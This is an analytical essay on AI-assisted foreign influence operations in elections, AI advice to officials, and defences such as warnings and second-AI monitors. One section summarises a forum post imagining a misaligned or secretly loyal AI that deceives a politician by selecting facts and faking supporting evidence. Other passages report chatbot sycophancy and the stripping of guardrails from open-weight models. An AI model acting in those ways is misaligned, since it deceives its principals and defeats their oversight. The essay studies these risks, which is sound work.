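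The use of AI is easier to identify in Moldova. Before the September 2025 parliamentary election, an undercover BBC reporter joined a network that offered people about $170 a month to post pro-Russian propaganda and taught them to write it with ChatGPT. The BBC linked the network to Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch living in Moscow, and found at least 90 TikTok accounts whose videos had received more than 23 million views since January. That is nearly ten views for each of Moldova's roughly 2.4 million people, though many of the views probably came from repeat viewers, people abroad or bots.

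The pro-European governing party still won 50 percent of the vote and kept its majority. The campaign may have won some votes, but the result also reflects Moldova's efforts to stop it, which included police raids and excluding two pro-Russian parties from the ballot. AI-written posts were only part of the Russian effort. Moldovan police said that Shor's network had also sent $15 million to more than 130,000 citizens in September 2024 alone, before that year's presidential election and referendum.

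Biro, Timofte and colleagues, from the Romanian outlet Context and the company Qriton Technologies, monitored 19 TikTok live sessions by Hungarian Prime Minister Viktor Orbán between 18 and 29 March 2026. They captured 257,667 comments from 12,558 users, or about 20 per user, and concluded that a coordinated campaign of fake activity had run across several sessions. They criticised TikTok for not stopping it sooner. Live sessions are a good place to fake a consensus because viewers see the comments while the politician is speaking. But the count includes comments by real supporters and opponents, and it doesn't measure whether the comments impressed any viewers.

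### The GoLaxy files

The leaked files that Nakasone and Goldstein discussed in August 2025 give a rare inside view of a campaign. Researchers at Vanderbilt University had obtained almost 400 pages from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with close ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The files describe a system that collects social media posts, builds profiles of individuals and uses language models to write messages tailored to each one. GoLaxy has disputed the researchers' account.

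According to the files, the company worked on Hong Kong when Beijing imposed its national security law there in 2020, and on Taiwan before its January 2024 election. It had also built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, though the researchers found no proof it had used them in a campaign.

Documents from inside a company are good evidence of what it was building and for whom, but much weaker evidence of results, because a contractor writes such papers partly to impress its customers. There is no independent count of how many people in Hong Kong or Taiwan read GoLaxy's messages. Taiwanese voters elected Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most disliked. The opposition in Hong Kong did collapse, but the police had arrested its leaders.

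### The American midterms of 2026

Researchers watched the midterms more closely than any of these elections. Storm-1516, a Russian group known for staging fake videos with actors, got the most attention. Two weeks before the vote, a new account with few followers posted two videos on X that made a false accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. According to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), 15 accounts that looked like bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. The threat intelligence company Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views of that video within 24 hours.

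Darren Linvill of Clemson University and several research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516, partly because the group often uses AI to replace an actor's face with another and because the large accounts had spread its material before. X suspended the original account and one of the large ones within about two days, and the other two large accounts deleted their posts. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that copies of similar videos about the Senate candidates Sherrod Brown and James Talarico were still online, some of them shared hundreds of times, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Are the AI Deepfake Videos Targeting Sherrod Brown and James Talarico?* (2026).

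View counts are a weak measure of reach because one person can account for several views, and many of the 857,000 must have come from people who couldn't vote in that race. AI also seems to have mattered less here than the three large accounts, since the video had hardly spread before they posted it. Face-swapping made the fake cheaper to produce, but the operation still needed influencers to reach an audience.

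Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on four platforms between 31 August and 19 October, covering six races in Georgia, Kansas, Maine, Michigan and Ohio. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, citing the New York Times, reports that Cyabra judged about one post in nine to show signs of fake activity. One account in Kansas, created in April, had posted nearly 11,000 times. But real users received 99.8 percent of the views on X. If fake posts were as common on X as in the whole sample, the average fake post there got roughly a sixtieth as many views as the average real one.

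These estimates depend heavily on what counts as fake. In 2022 Cyabra estimated that 13.7 percent of Twitter profiles were inauthentic, while Twitter put fake and spam accounts at under 5 percent of its daily active users, according to The Straits Times' *Fake US election-related accounts proliferating on X, study says* (2024). The two percentages also use different totals, since not every profile is active daily. A monitoring firm has a commercial reason to find many fake accounts, whereas a platform benefits from finding few. Cyabra didn't establish who ran the accounts in 2026, so some or all may have been American.

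Assessments after the midterm elections were fairly reassuring. Chris Krebs, who led the American election-security agency CISA until 2020, said on KJZZ's *Former CISA Director Chris Krebs discusses the security of the midterm elections* (2026) that the election was as secure as any in recent years. He thought Russia's interest in France, Poland and Israel had stretched it thin. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*, the New York Times reported that American officials had found "subdued" foreign operations and that Russian campaigns against Democrats had gained little traction.

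The Democrats won the 2026 US midterms by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Talarico won even though his opponent's campaign had released an AI-generated video of him defacing a Bible. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026) reports that three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles. This is good evidence that foreign campaigns didn't decide the election, but it doesn't rule out that they cost some Democrats a few votes, since the winners might otherwise have won by more.

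### What AI developers have reported

AI developers can see some operations that outsiders can't, because the operators are their customers. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 false personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Claude wrote posts for the personas and decided when each account should comment, like or share, an early example of AI taking over managers' work as well as writers'. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled state campaigns but could not confirm that any state was paying for them.

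OpenAI has published the most cases. In June 2025 it described a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts and replies to them, so that the posts would seem popular. The operators also used it to draft their performance reviews. A Russian operation aimed at Germany's 2025 election had an X account with about 27,000 followers and a Telegram channel with fewer than 2,000. In October 2026, according to CNA, OpenAI described a campaign linked to Iran that had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025. Most of the articles were about relations between Iran and the United States, and the campaign published them faster after war broke out between the two countries in February.

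Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of influence operations' use of its Gemini models. They used Gemini for research, translation and drafting. Google concluded that AI let operators work faster and produce more, but had not given them new abilities.

Meta mostly sees a campaign's accounts, not how its posts were written. In the first quarter of 2025 it removed operations from China, Iran and Romania, and said it had caught them before they built a real audience. The Romanian network had 658 Facebook accounts and had spent about $177,000 on advertisements, but only about 18,300 accounts followed its pages. According to Zerkalo.az's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, Meta reported in August 2026 a small Iranian network that posted about American politics, partly with AI-generated material.

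Most of these operations reached few real people. But Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, describes such threat reports as offering only "a glimpse" of changing tactics, and the reports are selective. An AI developer can see only the operations that use its own service. A careful government would run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no American company could observe it. The companies also decide what to publish, and reporting that they stopped an operation early makes them look competent. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent clumsy operators, and the average reach of all operations could be higher than the average in these reports.

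### Why effects are hard to establish

The effect of an operation that posts to a whole country is hard to measure because there is no comparable group of people who weren't exposed to it. Comparing polls from before and after doesn't solve this, because other events in the same weeks can also change opinion, and an ordinary poll is too imprecise to detect a one-point shift. Georgescu's rise was large enough to see without a comparison group, but it could have had many causes, including voters' anger at the main parties.

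Secrecy makes the effects of influence operations harder to measure, because researchers can study only the operations that someone has discovered, often late. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that targets also have a reason to keep quiet. If the most effective operations are the least likely to be discovered, judging by the known failures underestimates what is possible. This doubt applies more to small operations aimed at a few people, since a campaign big enough to move millions of voters would be hard to hide.

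Official findings on election interference are often narrower than readers suppose. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a classified American assessment found no evidence that any adversary had successfully interfered in 2024. American intelligence agencies have not usually tried to measure how propaganda affects voters. They said in their public report on the 2016 election that they had made no such assessment because they do not study American public opinion.

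Nearly everyone who reports on a campaign has a reason to make it look bigger. The Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor behind the long-running operation known as Doppelgänger, counted Western articles and official statements about its work and presented them to the Kremlin as proof of success. CNA reports that in October 2026 Alethea found Doppelgänger aiming more than 150,000 posts on X at American, Israeli and French elections at once. That number would look impressive in a contractor's report whether or not anyone read the posts. Security firms sell protection against such threats, and losing candidates prefer to blame foreign interference rather than their own failings. A government that wants to keep an opponent off the ballot also benefits from a frightening account of the foreign help that opponent received.

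Platforms could produce much better evidence. A company that suspected a network of accounts was fake but hadn't yet removed it could hide the network's posts from a random half of users and survey both halves later. This would raise an ethical problem, because the company would knowingly show propaganda to the other half. A less troubling method would use delays that occur anyway, such as when a takedown reaches some countries a few days before others. Outside researchers can't use either method without the companies' data.

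### Gains that need no persuasion

A foreign government may benefit from an influence campaign even if its posts change nobody's mind. Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of Russia's 2016 influence campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. People who doubt that one election was legitimate can be more willing to believe claims of fraud in the next. If so, news coverage of the operation did more for Russia than the posts did. This is plausible, but the effect is almost impossible to separate from that of American politicians who made similar claims to much larger audiences.

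Russian operators seem to want this result. American lawmakers who had read a classified assessment in October 2026 said Russia was trying to create chaos and distrust, according to KPBS. Linvill doubts that the videos persuade anyone, but thinks they can reinforce what people already believe. Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, thinks operators in the last days of a campaign aim to make people angry or afraid enough to affect turnout. The BBC found that the network had also asked its recruits in Moldova to conduct an unofficial opinion poll, which could later support a claim that the government had stolen the election.

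Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes, told CNA that fakes can also weaken genuine evidence by allowing people to dismiss it as made up. Domestic politicians with something to hide are likely to benefit most. It is less clear how another state would turn this general doubt into a concession on trade or territory, since a public that trusts nothing won't trust the foreign government either.

The annulment of Romania's presidential vote is the most concrete of these effects. Whoever ran the campaign for Georgescu, Romania spent almost six months without a newly elected president, and its courts had to defend the decision to cancel a national vote. In February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, used the case to accuse European governments of fearing their own voters. The episode harmed Romania and was divisive for NATO. But Romania stayed in the alliance and kept supporting Ukraine,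 so any Russian gain was much smaller than the change in policy that a Georgescu presidency might have brought.

An influence operation can also use up its target's time. *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta staffed election centres around the clock while the American government was cutting back its own work against foreign influence. AI shifts the balance towards the attacker, because a fake that takes minutes to make can occupy several experts for a day. But the attacker's managers also have limited time. According to Krebs, Russia had too many elections and protests to attend to at once.

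## Whether AI can sway leaders and officials

A committee of a dozen people can decide a sanctions package or a port lease. A foreign state that persuaded two of its members might gain more than by reaching a million voters. But officials are hard to persuade. They have staff who check claims, rivals who benefit from their mistakes, and good reason to suspect anyone who wants something from them. People who think AI's political skill could be decisive expect it to get past these defences, or expect officials to lower them because AI is so useful. Sceptics expect the defences to hold, as they usually do against human lobbyists.

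AI could affect official decisions in several ways, and they don't all benefit the same state. Outsiders, including foreign governments, can use AI to write to officials, which helps the sender. Officials can also ask an AI system for advice, which helps their own country if the advice is good, but if someone has slanted it, that party benefits instead. Finally, a government can benefit from using AI to plan its own diplomacy and bargaining.

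### Letters to legislators

The best evidence on letters from outside is a 2020 field experiment by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, described in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and GPT-3, an early language model, used these as examples to write more. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 American state legislators. They assumed that a busy office wouldn't answer a letter it recognised as machine-written.

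Legislators answered the AI's letters only about 2 percentage points less often than the students'. Response rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy, while the gap was about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. A few of the AI's letters contained telltale mistakes, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" called herself a single father. Current models would rarely make that mistake.

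A reply shows that an office took the letter seriously enough to answer, but it doesn't show that the legislator changed a view or a vote. Kreps and Kriner worry more about the effect on the legislative agenda. Politicians have treated mail as a sign of what voters care about because writing it took effort. If writing a letter no longer takes effort, politicians may have to rely on polls and town meetings instead.

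Mass comments might matter when only a few officials vote on a decision. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air quality regulator voted 7–5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. If one member of the majority had switched, the vote would have been tied. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the board had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, while an agenda item usually attracts a handful. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, five answered, and three of them said they knew nothing about the comments.

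People inside the agency thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the board. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. It is also unclear what the AI did, since ordinary software can send 20,000 emails too.

Legislators' offices are already adapting to AI-written messages. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* quotes a caseworker for a British MP who estimated that AI had helped write about half of the emails her office received. Another MP's office has stopped answering automated letter campaigns. A foreign government that sent such messages would therefore be using a method that officials trust less each year. It would also have to impersonate local voters, because legislators have little reason to care what foreigners think about a local issue such as furnaces. If the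 impersonation were exposed, it could help the other side.

### Officials who ask for advice

Officials who consult a chatbot are asking for its advice, whether or not they follow it. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, such as by asking what others had done, according to Euronews' *لم نصوت لتشات جي بي تي* (2025). His spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into them. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, told Stokel-Walker that he also uses AI regularly, as reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (2026). In March 2026 the US Senate cleared three chatbots for official work, including research and briefing material, according to Market Realist's *US Senate members can now use ChatGPT and other AI tools*.

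Much of this use is undisclosed. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found at least one AI-generated paragraph in more than 15 percent of British parliamentary motions and more than 9 percent of Swedish ones by 2026.

Some governments are more careful. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that Britain's technology secretary and AI minister do not use chatbots for ministerial business, although the previous technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked ChatGPT for policy advice. The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026) reports that Ireland's finance department doesn't let AI generate ministerial speeches or memos for the government. The department still allows AI as an aid, so such rules limit what AI writes more than what it suggests.

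A leader can also consult an AI system without being swayed by it. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted answers from Google's Gemini to defend his decision to have the heads of two investigation and prosecution agencies attend cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians asked Gemini their own questions and got answers that supported them. One accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question", according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026). Lee had been calling for the agency heads to attend since January, so he was using Gemini to defend a view he already held. Before taking office, he had said that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, as The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* recalls. That remark is more relevant here because a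 slant in the research could affect a decision before the president had formed a view.

Chatbots tend to favour what the user already thinks. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people used a language model while making 30 different kinds of decisions. In all 30, the model was more agreeable than disagreeable, and it framed its advice to favour people's first inclination. Such an assistant may make a leader more confident in a bad plan, but it is poorly suited to steering anyone towards a foreign government's preferred policy. A developer could train the model not to do this, or let it keep agreeing with users on most questions and slant its answers on a few.

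### How far people defer to AI advice

People can trust an AI adviser without doing anything differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide how to donate after talking with an AI adviser, talking with another person or getting no advice. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. By contrast, in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI system told to raise money was very successful. The results may differ because a persuader pushes everyone to give more, while an adviser may lead some people to give more and others to give less.

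The closest evidence on officials comes from the military. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. The table covers easier trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer:

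| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

Both groups ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, but they can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025, so growing familiarity with AI might also have contributed.

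The cadets could check the aircraft's shape against a guide, but a minister who asks how Beijing will react to a new tariff has no such guide and may never learn whether the answer was right. On the other hand, ministers answer publicly for their mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that over-reliance on automated advice appears to vary with the task and with how accountable people are, so the result for cadets could overstate or understate ministers' over-reliance.

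Professionals also respond differently depending on how much authority an AI system has. VCU Wilder School summarises two large crisis simulations that Christopher Whyte ran with military and policy professionals. Participants behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis when AI was only an aid, but they hesitated and asked for more intelligence when it had authority to make decisions. A state hoping to steer foreign officials would therefore do better with an AI that seems only to assist them than with one that gives orders.

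False information from AI has already been used to support at least one important decision. Police in the English West Midlands supported a ban on Israeli football fans with evidence that included an earlier visit by the fans' team. An AI tool had invented the visit, and the local police chief resigned in January 2026. Nobody had planted the error, but the case shows that an organisation whose job includes checking evidence can fail to catch a false claim.

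### Planning and bargaining

Governments have begun using AI to prepare for negotiations. In November 2026 the Kremlin envoy Kirill Dmitriev described asking an AI model to draft a diplomatic agreement, then asking how the text could better reflect Russia's position and concerns, according to АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026). ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026) reports that he said Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough". He had also spoken of discussing Russia with Grok, an American model. If an envoy drafted terms on a rival country's system, the system's operator might learn what his government wanted most.

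Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built his own AI assistant, which turns speeches, transcripts and other material into a searchable memory. He jokes that he doesn't dare switch it off. Mint's *Singapore's top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI* quotes him on its limits: "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability."

Raja Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, expects such tools to help smaller states most. Large countries have often had an advantage in negotiations because they could send more experts, and he thinks a delegation of five with good AI might match the drafting and analysis of fifty. This is plausible for talks that involve thousands of pages of technical annexes, such as trade talks. Such help would matter less in a territorial dispute, where the outcome depends more on what each side can threaten or offer than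 on drafting and analysis.

These accounts describe how officials prepare but don't show what their countries gained. Researchers can't rerun a treaty negotiation without AI to compare the results, and a government that got better terms because of AI would have little reason to tell the other side. The main evidence on whether AI bargains well therefore comes from games and simulations.

Cicero, the Meta agent that played the board game Diplomacy, scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games in 2022. Much of its success seems to have come from planning rather than persuasion. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but had limited ability to persuade or deceive them.

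Current language models write far better than Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, did. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators that then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warmer negotiators did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share for themselves. So instructions affect how well AI negotiators do, and advice from research on human negotiation still helps. But unlike leaders and officials, the agents had no voters or allies to answer to and couldn't be dismissed for conceding too much.

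Tests of AI models on foreign policy give reasons for caution. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had leading models play out nuclear crises against each other. Claude managed escalation much as a skilled human would, GPT was prone to wishful thinking, and Gemini was Machiavellian. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* tested models on 400 scenarios written by international relations scholars. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* describes the result as a systematic bias towards escalation, though CSIS thinks careful instructions and further training could reduce such biases.

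A government that followed biased AI advice could get into a crisis it didn't want, so using AI for strategy may weaken a state as well as strengthen it. The experienced diplomats best able to catch such bias may be the first to lose their jobs to AI, according to fp21.

### Persuasion or deference

AI could influence officials even if they are hard to persuade in conversation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that people wrongly picture AI persuasion as a sales pitch. It considers AI that is better than humans at every job that can be done remotely and is trying to make officials believe something false. The AI might do this because its goals differ from its makers', or because a foreign state tampered with its training to give it a secret loyalty.

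In the post's main example, an AI system tries to make a politician distrust a longtime adviser. The politician once ignored its warnings about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that the adviser is disloyal. A think tank's report and a flood of constituents' emails support this claim, but AI has written or amplified much of both. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI supplies weak ones. It may not need to lie often, since it can choose which true facts the politician sees.

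The politician could stop trusting the AI, but would then work more slowly than rivals who still trusted it. The post claims only that AI could convince someone of something "slightly crazy" that fits what they already believe, not that 1 + 1 = 3.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reaches a similar conclusion from history. Lenin and Napoleon gained enormous power with human abilities, so an AI system that was only slightly better might do the same through a human ally. It could also back several ambitious people and concentrate on those who made progress. But the examples don't show that anyone could have picked the winners in advance, and both men took over societies already in upheaval. One commenter doubts that AI will improve as fast at persuasion as at mathematics, because evolution has had far longer to make humans good at persuasion. Another expects that if AI gave everyone this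 skill, more people would compete for power and power would end up more evenly spread.

A commenter on the post about the politician objects that governments already depend on technical advisers who exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases. These advisers have a good deal of influence, but nobody would call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expects AI to be much the same unless events become too fast or complicated for leaders to follow, even with help from advisers who disagree.

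The post's author replies that a human adviser usually influences few decision-makers, who do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI system could advise many at once, summarise their documents and do some of that thinking for them. The commenter accepts that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to such capable AI, but says the problem is then "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence", not persuasion.

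The commenter is right about the name. If influence comes from deference, a system could score poorly in persuasion experiments and still steer a cabinet after a year of good advice. Teaching officials to spot manipulative arguments would then help less than giving them a second AI adviser from a different supplier. To gain this influence, a foreign state would need to control or corrupt an assistant that officials already relied on, which is much harder than writing them letters. The officials in *AI 2027* who come to rely on Agent-5 defer to it in this way.

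None of the experiments with cadets, professionals or ordinary participants tested deference built up through long, successful use. The cadets had used their AI adviser for only minutes, so their reluctance to accept even good advice is weak evidence of how a minister would behave after successfully following an assistant for two years. A government exercise lasting several months could come closer to testing this. Officials would agree beforehand that the exercise might include deception, then work with a reliable AI adviser until the organisers had it recommend something unusual and wrong, such as shutting out a trusted colleague.

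## Whether a lead in AI influence would last

A government that could sway foreign voters and officials with AI would gain a strategic advantage only if its rivals couldn't soon do the same and its targets couldn't protect themselves. Suppose one country's system moves people 14 points towards its position and a rival's system moves the same people 12 points the other way. If the two effects simply subtract, the first country gains only 2 points.

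### How quickly rivals catch up

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on an index of ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Open-weight models lag further behind in some skills, by six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven in a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

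These figures compare released models, so a government with early access to a company's unreleased systems could be further ahead. No comparable index seems to exist for political skill.

The price of a given level of AI ability also falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At these rates, an AI service that costs a foreign ministry $1 million this year would cost between $77,000 and $200,000 next year. Falling prices help poorer governments most with tools that run all day, such as an assistant for every diplomat. They would hardly change the cost of a chatbot campaign, since Chen and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 5 cents per conversation.

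The United States is trying to slow China's AI development. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using overseas data centres to get round limits on importing chips. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas data centres entirely. The rule would do much less to stop an influence campaign, because a million conversations at 5 cents each would need about $50,000 of computing.

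American officials also object to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. One official told Reuters in November 2026 that the US government considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### Whether persuasive skill spreads faster

A lead in persuasion is probably smaller than a lead in general ability. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training could outweigh a tenfold difference in computing power. AI's lead over human experts also seems to come largely from writing long, dense messages almost instantly, which any modern language model can do. But nobody has directly measured the gap between countries, and the six models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested against human experts all came from American companies.

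Distillation might not fully transfer a model's ability to persuade, since training models to imitate persuasive conversations had no reliable effect in *Levers*. A developer can copy another model's replies, but it has to survey real people to learn what changes their minds. This is a small obstacle for a government, because the 56,000 conversations behind the *Levers* reward model would cost a few hundred thousand pounds at the pay rates in these experiments.

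Opinions also drift back, which limits the value of a lead. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, typically ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, so AI's advantage over the human persuaders had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. A government would therefore do best to use a lead shortly before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as Denmark's 1992 referendum.

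If every government could use the best AI systems, theps suppliers of those systems might gain power instead. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could decide which positions its models will argue for. Most of the leading suppliers are American, so Washington could in principle press them to refuse a rival's campaigns. But a customer they refused could switch to an open-weight model about four months behind the best systems, so this leverage is weak unless the gap grows.

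### When people hear both sides

AI systems arguing for opposite sides might cancel each other out. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raised this possibility but left it open. Nobody seems to have tested it directly by having two equally good AI systems argue opposite sides of a political question to the same person and measuring the change in that person's attitude. The closest evidence comes from research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but that research measures whether people reach the right answer.

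Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer. Hearing both sides raised the share of correct judgements from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while with a single adviser it went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

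The single adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the person had started out right. People gave up the correct answer in about half of those sessions. People who had started out right and heard both advisers gave up the correct answer in only 12 to 20 percent of sessions, depending on how confident they had been.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with unfamiliar questions about science and technology. Hearing two opposing AI systems raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single AI adviser made no reliable difference.

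People who heard opposing arguments in these experiments became more accurate, presumably because the facts favoured one side. This suggests that a government spreading a false story would lose more to an equally good opponent than a government making a reasonable case against a tariff. Many political disputes have no correct answer, and people who hear both sides of those might return to their original view or pick whichever argument they already preferred.

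*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) measured the opinions of 83 people. Of those who talked with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent of those who talked with a balanced one. Among those whose chatbot always agreed with them, 33 percent also changed their opinion, so some of the changes in the balanced group may be ordinary wavering. The result fits the idea that balance removes much of a chatbot's effect on opinions, but each group had fewer than 30 people.

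All these experiments gave the two sides an equal chance to be heard. In a real campaign by a foreign government, its opponents may not know that the campaign is under way, and people who have already heard one side may not listen to the other.

### Warnings, labels and second opinions

A short warning can remove about half of AI's persuasive effect. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a notice explaining that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present only one side. Those who read the notice changed their attitudes 48 percent less than those who did not (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 60 percent), and their general trust in AI did not detectably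 fall.

In one experiment, some people also learned which way the model would argue, but this made no detectable further difference. A government could therefore usefully warn its public before identifying any particular foreign operation.

Simply telling people that they are talking to an AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to do this since 2 August 2026. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a prominent label of this kind on 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved people 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. Almost everyone knew that it was a chatbot anyway. The shift was only 6.3 points in another group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions to persuade them and not to reveal this goal.

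General warnings are more useful against covert operations because they don't depend on the operator's honesty. In both sets of experiments, people read the notice immediately before the conversation, and they might start to ignore it if they saw it every day.

People can also have their own AI watch for manipulation when they talk with another AI. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people, who made decisions on hiring, investment and other matters while talking with an AI system that sometimes had a hidden goal. When it did, people made the decision it was steering them toward 65 percent of the time. That fell to 30 percent when a second AI privately warned them about manipulation. The second AI was a weaker model than the first, so defenders may not need technology as good as the attacker's.

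Some of these people would have made the same choice without steering, and none of the choices were political. The second AI also raised false alarms, which made people about 9 points less likely to make the right decision when their assistant was honest. Even so, the result supports giving officials a second AI adviser from a different supplier.

Help in spotting manipulation seems to work best when it takes little effort to use. *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that people complied less with manipulation when an alert appeared as it was happening. Requiring them to write a response to the alert had no detectable extra benefit. People rarely flagged manipulation themselves, even when the alerts changed their behaviour, so a defence that relies on user reports would miss most cases.

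### Blocking an operation

AI developers can refuse to serve influence operations. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban deceptive content about elections, according to El Financiero. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disabled accounts that used Claude to write content for Russian state media, including false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025. The company may have disabled the accounts earlier, but the announcement came about a year too late to warn voters. In October, OpenAI described a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank. The think tank hired unsuspecting staff as part of an effort to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

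An operator who loses access to a closed model can download an open-weight one. Semafor notes in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) that such a model's guardrails can be removed. A ban therefore sets a competent operator back about four months of progress and leaves them to run the model themselves.

Losing its social media accounts probably damages an influence operation more than losing its text, because an audience takes longer to replace. But the platform has to act faster than X did against the fake video about a Senate candidate in the 2026 midterms.

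### The American cuts

Spotting a foreign campaign early requires combining secret intelligence with what technology companies and local officials notice. The United States has dismantled much of its capacity to do this. Homeland Security Newswire's *Clear and Present Danger*, an editor's opinion piece, lists units that the Trump administration closed in 2025 at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department. That August, the administration sharply reduced the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracked foreign campaigns for the intelligence agencies. The administration argued that such programmes restricted free speech, El Financiero reports.

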